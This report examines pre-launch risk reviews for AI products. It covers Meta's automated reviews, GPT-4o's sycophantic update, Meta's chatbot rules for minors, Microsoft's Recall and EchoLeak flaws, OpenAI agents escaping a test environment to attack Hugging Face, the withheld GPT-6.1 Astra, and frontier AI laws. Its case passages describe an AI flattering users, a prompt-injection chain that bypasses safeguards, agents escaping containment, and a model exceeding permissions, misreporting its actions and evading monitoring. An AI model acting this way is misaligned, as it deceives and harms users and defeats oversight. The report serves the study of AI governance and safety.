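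Adamov and colleagues tested their own product on only two applications, and their score did not penalise false or irrelevant threats. They reasonably argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but without a penalty, a tool could improve its score by listing thousands of threats. They also acknowledge that GPT-5 may have seen the two public applications in training, and they renamed them to reduce this risk. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat models of cloud systems, raises a similar concern that many security tests may confuse memorisation with real understanding. The mail assistant is a new product, so a tool that had partly memorised VulnBank would do worse on it.

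Companies usually respond to such doubts by having a person check the model's output. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a small pilot study, suggests that this check may be weak. Its 41 participants judged which security threats were real in two scenarios. The groups that could consult a language model accepted more false threats, and everyone in those groups took the first advice it gave. These groups also reported knowing less about security, so the model may not have caused the errors. Still, a company can't assume that reviewers, especially beginners, will judge independently after reading a model's confident answer.

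### Meta automates its risk reviews

In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US public radio network NPR, described internal documents setting out Meta's plan to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Until then, people had carried out almost all of these reviews, and product teams needed the reviewers' approval before releasing a change to billions of users.

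Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision". This lists the risk areas and the requirements the project must meet, and the team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. People can still review a project, for example if it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback, but they no longer do so by default. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

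A former Meta executive, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told NPR that if the process meant more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", it would create higher risks. Opposition matters because a reviewer who can delay a launch may force a team to defend its design rather than just describe it in a questionnaire.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline the reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far.

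Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Meta did not explain in this reply how it knows that a decision is low-risk. If the questionnaire classifies a dangerous project as low-risk, the human experts may never see it.

Meta gave a fuller account to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's description a mischaracterisation and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write down in advance the decisions that don't need a nuanced discussion, and a system then applies them, for example by checking a new product against rules on deleting data. A person reviews any issue that the system flags or the rules don't cover.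 Sherman did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision.

The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. If people wrote all the rules, Sherman can reasonably say that people made the decisions. But NPR's sources worried that nobody would look at most projects before launch. Sherman's explanation doesn't remove that worry, because people writing a rule can't consider products that haven't been proposed yet.

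By March 2026, Meta was describing a larger role for AI. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), a post by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says that AI does a first pass "in most cases" and experts double-check for accuracy. The AI fills in documents, scans proposals for possible problems and suggests remedies while engineers are still writing the code. This could answer Shostack's complaint about reviews that start too late. Protti says the goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback".

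Protti writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, which explains much of the appeal of automation. If it conducted 30,000 over 250 working days, its reviewers would have to finish 120 a day. They would have little time for many of them, and automation could free them to study the difficult ones. Protti doesn't make clear whether experts double-check every first pass or only a sample. Protti also claims that the programme finds problems faster and more accurately, but gives no error rates.

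### The figures that would settle the dispute

A claim that a system is "more accurate" can be misleading when serious risks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta reviews 20,000 projects and 200 of them contain a serious risk. A system that approved everything would be right 99 per cent of the time but catch none of the serious risks. A system that flagged 160 of the 200 risky projects, along with 400 harmless ones, would be right only 97.8 per cent of the time but catch 80 per cent of the serious risks.

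Meta would therefore have to publish the share of serious risks that its automated review misses, along with its definition of "serious". It should report separately how often the system rates a project low-risk when experts would have sent it to a human reviewer. It would also need to publish the false alarm rate, because reviewers who receive hundreds of groundless warnings a week will start to ignore them.

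These figures would be hard to interpret without the same figures for human reviewers on the same projects. An automated system that missed 20 per cent of serious risks would be alarming if people missed 5 per cent, but an improvement if they missed 40 per cent. Meta's critics haven't shown that the old reviews were good. One former employee told NPR that public scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously, which suggests that human reviewers also missed problems or that the company ignored what they found.

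The audits that Meta mentions could produce such figures, but only if they are large enough. In the invented example, the better system clears 19,440 projects, of which 40 are dangerous. Auditors who examined 500 of the cleared projects at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding none of the 40. They would have to examine about 1,450 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Meta could make better use of the auditors' time by sampling more heavily from projects that involve children, AI or new uses of personal data, as long as it corrected for this when it calculated the overall rate.

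The auditors should also reach their own conclusion before they see the system's. If they start from its answer, they may just agree with it, as the participants in the 2024 pilot seem to have done. Meta could test for this by adding fictitious projects with known problems to the queue, much as Stevens and colleagues used a fictitious plan, and counting how many the system and its human checkers approve.

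It would also help to know the number of serious incidents per thousand releases after launch for each type of review. But Meta couldn't compare these rates directly, because people review the riskier projects, which could lead to more incidents even if people are the better reviewers. For a fair comparison, Meta could randomly choose some projects that the system considers low-risk and have people review them as well.

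### Consistency and new risks

Automation probably applies known rules more reliably than people do. Suppose a company requires every product to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. A tired reviewer may forget to check this, but software can check it 20,000 times a year. When the law changes, the company can update one rule instead of retraining hundreds of people. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because "humans can only do so much". She also wanted people to check the systems.

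An automated system that applies rules consistently also repeats any mistakes in them. If the deletion rule leaves out backup copies, every product will pass with the same fault, while a group of human reviewers might include one who asks about backups. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product, or make up for flawed company policies. It mentions Meta's rules for chatbots, which the company changed only after news reports about sexual conversations with minors. An automated check would pass a product that followed a bad rule.

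Suppose the mail assistant had gone through a questionnaire written before prompt injection was widely known. The team would truthfully answer that the product reads email with the user's permission, encrypts its data and deletes it on request, and the assistant would pass every rule. Sherman says that issues outside the rules go to a person, but software can send an issue to a person only if the answers reveal it. The answers would not reveal the risk of prompt injection unless a question asked whether strangers can write text that the model will read.

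Human reviewers can also miss new risks, and a language model given the whole design could find risks that a fixed questionnaire would miss. The unlisted but plausible threats in the 2025 experiment are modest evidence of this, so EPIC's first claim may be too absolute. But most of the available scores measure how well a tool finds threats already on a list, so they can't support a claim about new ones.

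A company could test this on its own past products by taking a risk that became known this year, running last year's questionnaire and model on products that turned out to have it, and counting how many would have been sent to a human reviewer. It should use a model whose training ended before the risk became public, since a newer one might have learned about it in training. The company could also give the same old documents to reviewers who hadn't heard of the risk, although such reviewers might be hard to find.

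## What have launch reviews caught, and what have they missed?

Tests that count how many listed threats people find leave out much of what happens in a real launch. A team can find a threat and score it too low, or score it correctly and fail to tell the person who approves the launch. Six public cases show more of the process. The useful questions in each are whether anyone foresaw the risk, whether they rated it correctly, whether the warning reached the people who decided, and whether those people acted on it.

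### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to seek a user's approval sycophancy. The release began on a Thursday, and OpenAI had started undoing it by Sunday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

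A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it, but nothing in the launch process required anyone to check for it. No launch test measured it, although Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

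The last check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. The users who received the new version liked it. But OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on this test because of the flattery, and the test couldn't show whether its answers deserved the approval.

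Averages also hide harm to a small group. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. An A/B test of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and if flattery made all 70 worse, the overall approval figures would hardly change.

Before each launch, OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to the model at length, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific objection in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found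 the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

If the testers reported only an odd tone, the people who approved the launch underrated a vague warning. Launching despite a specific objection about sycophancy would be closer to accepting a known risk. In both accounts, the decision-makers heard about the unease but gave more weight to the favourable figures, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

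OpenAI first reduced the damage with a quick change to the model's instructions, then rolled the model back, which took about 24 hours. It returned to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had complained were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback is also a launch decision, and whoever makes it should look at the older version's known faults.

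OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because users could see it and complained. It was slower to notice distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological harm. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't measure the April update's effects, because it was in general use for only a few days.

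After the April update, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a release. It hadn't announced that update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company also committed to acting on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier.

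The new rule is sensible, but to follow it, executives have to give up measurable growth because a few colleagues have a bad feeling. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Such a target makes it harder to withhold a version that people return to every day, as they did with the April update in testing.

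### Meta's written rules for chatbots

Meta had written rules for how its chatbots could talk to children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of an August 2025 Reuters investigation, describes more than 200 pages of internal standards that defined what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. One passage allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and another limited how they could describe children under 13. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

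Someone who writes an age limit into such a rule has thought about children using the product, so a failure to anticipate child users can't explain this case. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

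Meta says the passages were a mistake. If so, several departments approved a text that contradicted company policy, perhaps because nobody had read all 200 pages closely. Otherwise, they read the passages and agreed to them. Either way, the approvals did little to protect children. A company can reduce this problem by asking each approver to record which parts they examined and what they wanted changed. A lawyer who checked only the section on medical advice would then not appear to have approved the rules on children.

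DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), also a Reuters reprint, describes emails from senior Meta staff that emerged in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024, around the time Meta released the chatbots, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that her staff should push to block this.

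Mark Zuckerberg seems to have accepted some of this advice. In a February message, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance, and to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach was unwise and worried that sexual conversations would become teenagers' main use of the product.

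The filing cites no messages by Zuckerberg, so all of this is second-hand, and the state chose which documents to cite. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. Still, the documents suggest that safety staff rated the risk as serious, that their warnings reached Zuckerberg, and that he accepted more risk than they recommended. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's email, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

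A proper risk acceptance would have recorded which risks Zuckerberg accepted, for which users, until when and why. Instead, the two sides are arguing over a meeting summary and other people's messages. The state built its case from what staff wrote, so a company's lawyers might conclude that staff should write less down. That might help the company in court, but the next head of child safety would not be able to find out what her predecessor had warned about.

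### Two Microsoft flaws that outsiders found

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature for a new range of Windows laptops. Recall saved pictures of the screen every few seconds so that users could search for things they had seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June and turn it on by default. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, examined preview software and found that Recall kept the text from those pictures in an ordinary database that malicious software on the laptop could copy.

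Microsoft had considered part of this risk. It stressed that Recall's screenshots stayed on the laptop and that Windows encrypted the disk. Disk encryption protects files if the laptop is lost, but not while the owner is logged in, because Windows then decrypts them for any program she runs, including malware. Recall also made malware far more dangerous, because a thief who previously had to wait for someone to type a password or open a bank statement could now collect months of screen contents at once.

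On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that it would decrypt data only after a face scan, fingerprint or PIN check. A week later the company postponed the wider release, and Recall did not reach ordinary users until April 2025. Microsoft knew how to build these protections, so its reviewers probably underrated the risk rather than finding it too hard to fix. Outsiders can't tell whether an internal reviewer had raised the same objection and been overruled. Less than three weeks before the announcement, chief executive Satya Nadella had told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, so a reviewer who objected would in principle have had strong support.

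Beaumont could examine Recall before its release because test software was already available. A product that runs only on its developer's servers, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder for outsiders to examine in advance. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents.

In June 2025 the security research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The flaw closely resembled the main threat to the mail assistant. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential material and send some of that material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure, and said the flaw had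 affected no customers.

Microsoft had clearly anticipated prompt injection, since Copilot had a filter for hostile instructions and restrictions on links and images that could carry data out. Aim Labs found a way past each of these safeguards and combined the bypasses into one attack. Microsoft's reviewers apparently hadn't anticipated this path through several safeguards, each of which might have looked adequate to the engineer who tested it. The mail assistant's worst leak was easy to miss for the same reason.

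EchoLeak also shows that a threat model can identify a threat correctly and still leave the product open to it. Copilot's risk register could have listed prompt injection from the first day, with filters as the treatment. The entry would have named the right threat, but its risk rating after safeguards would have been too low until someone tried the attack Aim Labs used.

### When testing itself caused the harm

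During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. A review before release would therefore not have examined it.

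OpenAI runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before deployment, so launch reviews depend on them. To see the models' full abilities, it ran this test without the level of safeguards that its released products have. That is reasonable, because a test with every filter switched on may only show how well the filters work. But it means a capable model can be most dangerous while people are still collecting the evidence for a launch decision.

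OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did little to close this gap, since it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The company used closed environments, so it had thought about containing its models, but it hadn't scrutinised the test as closely as it would have scrutinised a product. A threat model of the test could have covered what a persistent agent might do with a task it couldn't solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and the company later found that these had contributed substantially to the agents' behaviour.

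There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, repaired the affected service and let the tests resume, and the attack began within a week.

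The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. As with the Challenger launch, people lower in the organisation knew something that the decision-makers didn't, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have suppressed a warning. Different people saw an agent on the internet, a security alert and a broken service, and treated them as separate problems. If there had been a shared register entry for "an agent gets out of its test environment", whoever recorded the third event might have seen the first two and asked whether testing should continue.

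OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders know less about these signals than about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to independently investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit therefore leaves out the decisions of May and June, which matter most for judging the company's oversight. The public account of those decisions is mainly OpenAI's own, although the company worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding.

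OpenAI now requires safety reviews between stages. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the research environment, so that staff can find weaknesses first. OpenAI says it no longer relies on closed environments alone and monitors frontier models in most settings.

Product teams can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. The mail assistant's first test was meant to prevent leaks, but it would have caused ten leaks if the volunteers had connected their real mailboxes. The test plan needed its own short threat model, and the simplest fix was to fill the mailboxes with invented messages.

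### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that didn't happen

Like the other cases, the GPT-6.1 Astra case became public because something had gone wrong, but this time the company found the problem before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, but in internal tests it sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

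OpenAI therefore anticipated the risk, tested for it, judged it too serious for release and withheld the model. This is an encouraging change from GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and its launch tests did not cover sycophancy. Seventeen months later, it stopped a launch partly because of how the model reported its work to users. That decision is what one would expect from the rules OpenAI adopted after GPT-4o, though the company hasn't said that those rules produced it.

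The two faults were also more dangerous together than separately. If the mail assistant emailed a supplier without permission but reported it honestly, the user could write to apologise. If it also left the email out of its report, she might find out only when the supplier sent an invoice. Good logs would help, but OpenAI designed the model to need less supervision, so fewer people would have been reading them.

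CBS News reported that the model OpenAI withheld was less likely than earlier ones to abandon a difficult task. Many customers would have liked that, so OpenAI gave up a selling point by withholding the model.

The decision is still limited evidence of OpenAI's normal practice. The company announced it about two months after the Hugging Face attack and days after disclosing that its agents had accessed information on US government websites. Another incident would have been especially damaging, so safety staff probably had more influence than usual. OpenAI also hasn't published the test results or the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set that standard in advance or how far the model fell short of it.

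Nobody can confirm that the release OpenAI withheld would have done harm. Users provide the evidence when a company launches a bad product, but the evidence about a withheld product stays in the laboratory, and the decision to withhold it may have been a false alarm. OpenAI could partly settle the question by repeating the failed tests on a corrected version and publishing both sets of results.

### Why six public cases give no failure rate

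Five of these six cases involve something that a review missed, underrated or let through, but failures are more likely than successes to become public, so the count doesn't show that launch reviews usually fail. Outsiders learn of a failure when users complain, researchers publish, or a court releases a company's emails. If a privacy specialist persuades the mail assistant's team to drop a feature early in design, nobody outside the company hears about it. GPT-6.1 Astra became known as a success only because people were expecting a release.

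The public record reveals little about how many risks launch reviews catch. Suppose that a group of companies has 100 serious risks in its products, and outsiders hear of eight that the reviews missed and two that they caught. The reviews may have caught 90 of the 100, with eight of the ten misses and two of the 90 catches becoming public. Or they may have caught only 20, with eight of the 80 misses and two of the 20 catches becoming public.

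Public cases probably also overrepresent faults that users notice, compared with unnoticed leaks and small mistakes that affect people one at a time. Hundreds of millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, but someone whose private mail has leaked may never find out.

The testers' unease about GPT-4o looks more decisive in hindsight than it was at the time, and testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had objected to all of them, their doubts about the April update would have been little use to the decision-makers, but ignoring the testers would be much harder to defend if they had objected only to that one. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which is nearer the truth. A company that wants to learn from its testers' intuitions should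 record them before every launch and compare them with what happens afterwards.

The people who describe these cases also have their own interests. OpenAI wrote the fullest account of the GPT-4o update and controls most of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack. New Mexico's attorney general selected the Meta emails to win a case, while researchers who discover a flaw benefit when it looks serious. The Meta and GPT-4o cases are easier to analyse than the Microsoft ones because employees' objections became public. Beaumont and Aim Labs could examine Microsoft's software, but they couldn't see what the company's reviewers had written to each other.

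In all five failures, the company seems to have already known about the general type of risk. The selection of cases may explain this, because a risk that nobody thought of leaves no worried emails for a court to release and no uneasy tester for a journalist to interview. The five failures are therefore weak evidence that thinking of risks matters less than rating them correctly or having the authority to act on them. The STRIDE exercise in which students missed 64 per cent of the threats is better evidence on that question, although it didn't involve a real launch.

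Most of the cases could fit more than one category. The table sorts them by the weakness that seems to have mattered most and gives the main reason to doubt each choice.

| Category | Case | Reason for the choice | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not imagined | EchoLeak | Microsoft had safeguards against prompt injection but apparently did not foresee this path through them | Its internal threat model isn't public, so someone may have foreseen the path and underrated it |
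| Underrated | GPT-4o update | Decision-makers gave the testers' unease less weight than favourable user figures | If testers clearly named sycophancy, this was closer to accepting a known risk |
| Underrated | Recall | Disk encryption covered a stolen laptop but not malicious software on a running one | Internal reviewers may have objected without success |
| Knowingly accepted | Meta's chatbot standards | Several departments approved written rules, and safety staff's warnings seem to have reached the chief executive | Meta calls the passages an error, and the emails are second-hand |
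| Outside the review's scope | Hugging Face incident | The main model was not meant for release, and the harm occurred during testing | Staff also underrated warnings in May and June |
| Caught | GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests found the problem, and OpenAI withheld the model | OpenAI published neither the results nor the standard, so it may have been a false alarm |

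## What does the law require, and what can outsiders check?

For most AI products, the steps described so far are voluntary. The EU and three US states require developers to assess risks before releasing an AI model, but only for the largest advanced models. The mail assistant's company bought its model from another firm, so it can launch without meeting these requirements. It still has to follow other laws, such as data protection law, which in Europe may require a written assessment of privacy risks.

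The state laws would hardly affect the launch review even if a frontier developer had built the assistant, because they deal with catastrophic risk and a leak of one user's invoices is far below that threshold. The threshold is the same as in OpenAI's governance framework (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident), except that the laws also count serious injuries. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

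### Four laws for the largest models

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties in their laws apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure, and has no revenue threshold.

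| Law | Whom it binds | Before release | Who must be responsible | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks | Under the Code, managers and staff with assigned duties | Under the Code, summaries where these help to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
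| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Assess catastrophic risk under the company's own framework | No particular post | The framework, and a transparency report for each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | No particular post, but the company gives the state three contacts | The same, plus a list of registered developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
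| Illinois SB 315, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same | The same | No particular post, but an auditor examines the authority of senior staff | The same, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company must also follow its framework.

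The law doesn't prescribe any tests or set a maximum level of risk for release. A developer can therefore comply by following a lax framework, or break the law by falling short of a strict one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although they have to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it.

New York imposes almost the same duties as California. But the amended text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and California's law doesn't contain those words.

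The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Act states the duties in general terms, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory works out how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office. The signatory also assigns responsibility for these risks at different levels of the company, which is presumably why OpenAI gave the board of its Irish subsidiary a role.

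A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but only $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005 per cent of its turnover. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the Californian penalty.

Legislators weakened two of the state laws before they took effect. To answer opponents, SB 53's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In New York, amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls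 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

None of the state laws requires an executive to sign off on a release, as Whitlock did for the mail assistant. But SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report such dangers to a manager, the attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't list outside assessors, so this part of the law may not protect a researcher who takes a concern to one.

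### Voluntary standards and threat modelling

The duties in the state laws don't mention threat models or risk registers by name. The EU's Code calls for "systemic risk modelling", which resembles threat modelling but covers only severe harm. For ordinary products, a company has to rely on voluntary standards.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is the closest match to the mail assistant's review. It applies to AI systems of any size and calls for threat modelling that includes attacks such as data poisoning. It also says developers should tell the organisations that run their systems about threats the developers couldn't resolve. If the firm that supplied the assistant's model followed this advice, Marsh's team would know more about the model's training data.

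NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is broader and less specific. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes documenting residual risk. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, published in December 2025, builds on its general Cybersecurity Framework, whose examples of good practice include threat models and a risk register.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to document its risk assessments and its plans for treating the risks. A register like the mail assistant's would meet much of this requirement. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows outside bodies to certify an organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has a system for managing AI risks, but not that anyone tested a particular product well. A large customer could still require certification before buying the mail assistant,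 which may matter more to a small company than a frontier law.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures resemble the duties in state law, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

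### Google's missing model card

Google had made similar promises before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish a report, including safety test results, on every major new model more powerful than the existing ones. It made related promises under a G7 code that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a model card, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Fortune, 9 April 2025).

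Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. The company published a model card later in April, after people had been using the model for weeks.

The missing card doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, but while customers were deciding whether to use the model, outsiders had only the company's assurance that it hadn't. Similarly, OpenAI had published its card for a product called Deep Research weeks late. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing in this way, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that the companies couldn't avoid.

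SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer that doesn't can face a penalty. Making a model available to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the law, so a small group of trusted testers could receive a model before any report appears. That exemption makes sense because the testers' results may belong in the report, but a company could abuse it by calling a wide release a test.

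### What a framework, a system card and an audit reveal

A published framework describes what a company intends to do, such as which abilities it tests for and who reviews the results. It can't show that anybody did the work on a particular launch. A system card (or model card) gives results for one model, so a reader can compare it with the framework. If the company promises outside testing of cyber abilities in its framework and the card mentions none, the reader can ask the company whether that testing took place.

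The state laws require only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. OpenAI's card for Astra contains much more, including the finding that the model can sometimes evade monitoring. But a card doesn't normally include tests that the team planned but dropped, objections from staff, or the risk register. A reader of the mail assistant's card might learn that two hostile emails out of 1,000 succeeded, but not that ten had succeeded two weeks earlier or that a tester still opposed the launch.

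An auditor can see some of what the company doesn't publish. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. They report on whether the company substantially complied with the law. They also assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. An auditor could find out, for instance, whether executives had read the test results before they approved a launch.

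The audit checks compliance, though, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model. A company that follows a weak framework could get a good report. The audit also isn't a condition of release, so a developer that launches a model every two months could release six between audits.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law lets the developer make the redactions, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but state officials may find that explanation hard to check without the full text.

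### Can outsiders verify the claims?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. The report, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report treats important questions as unsettled, including how much detail a safety framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

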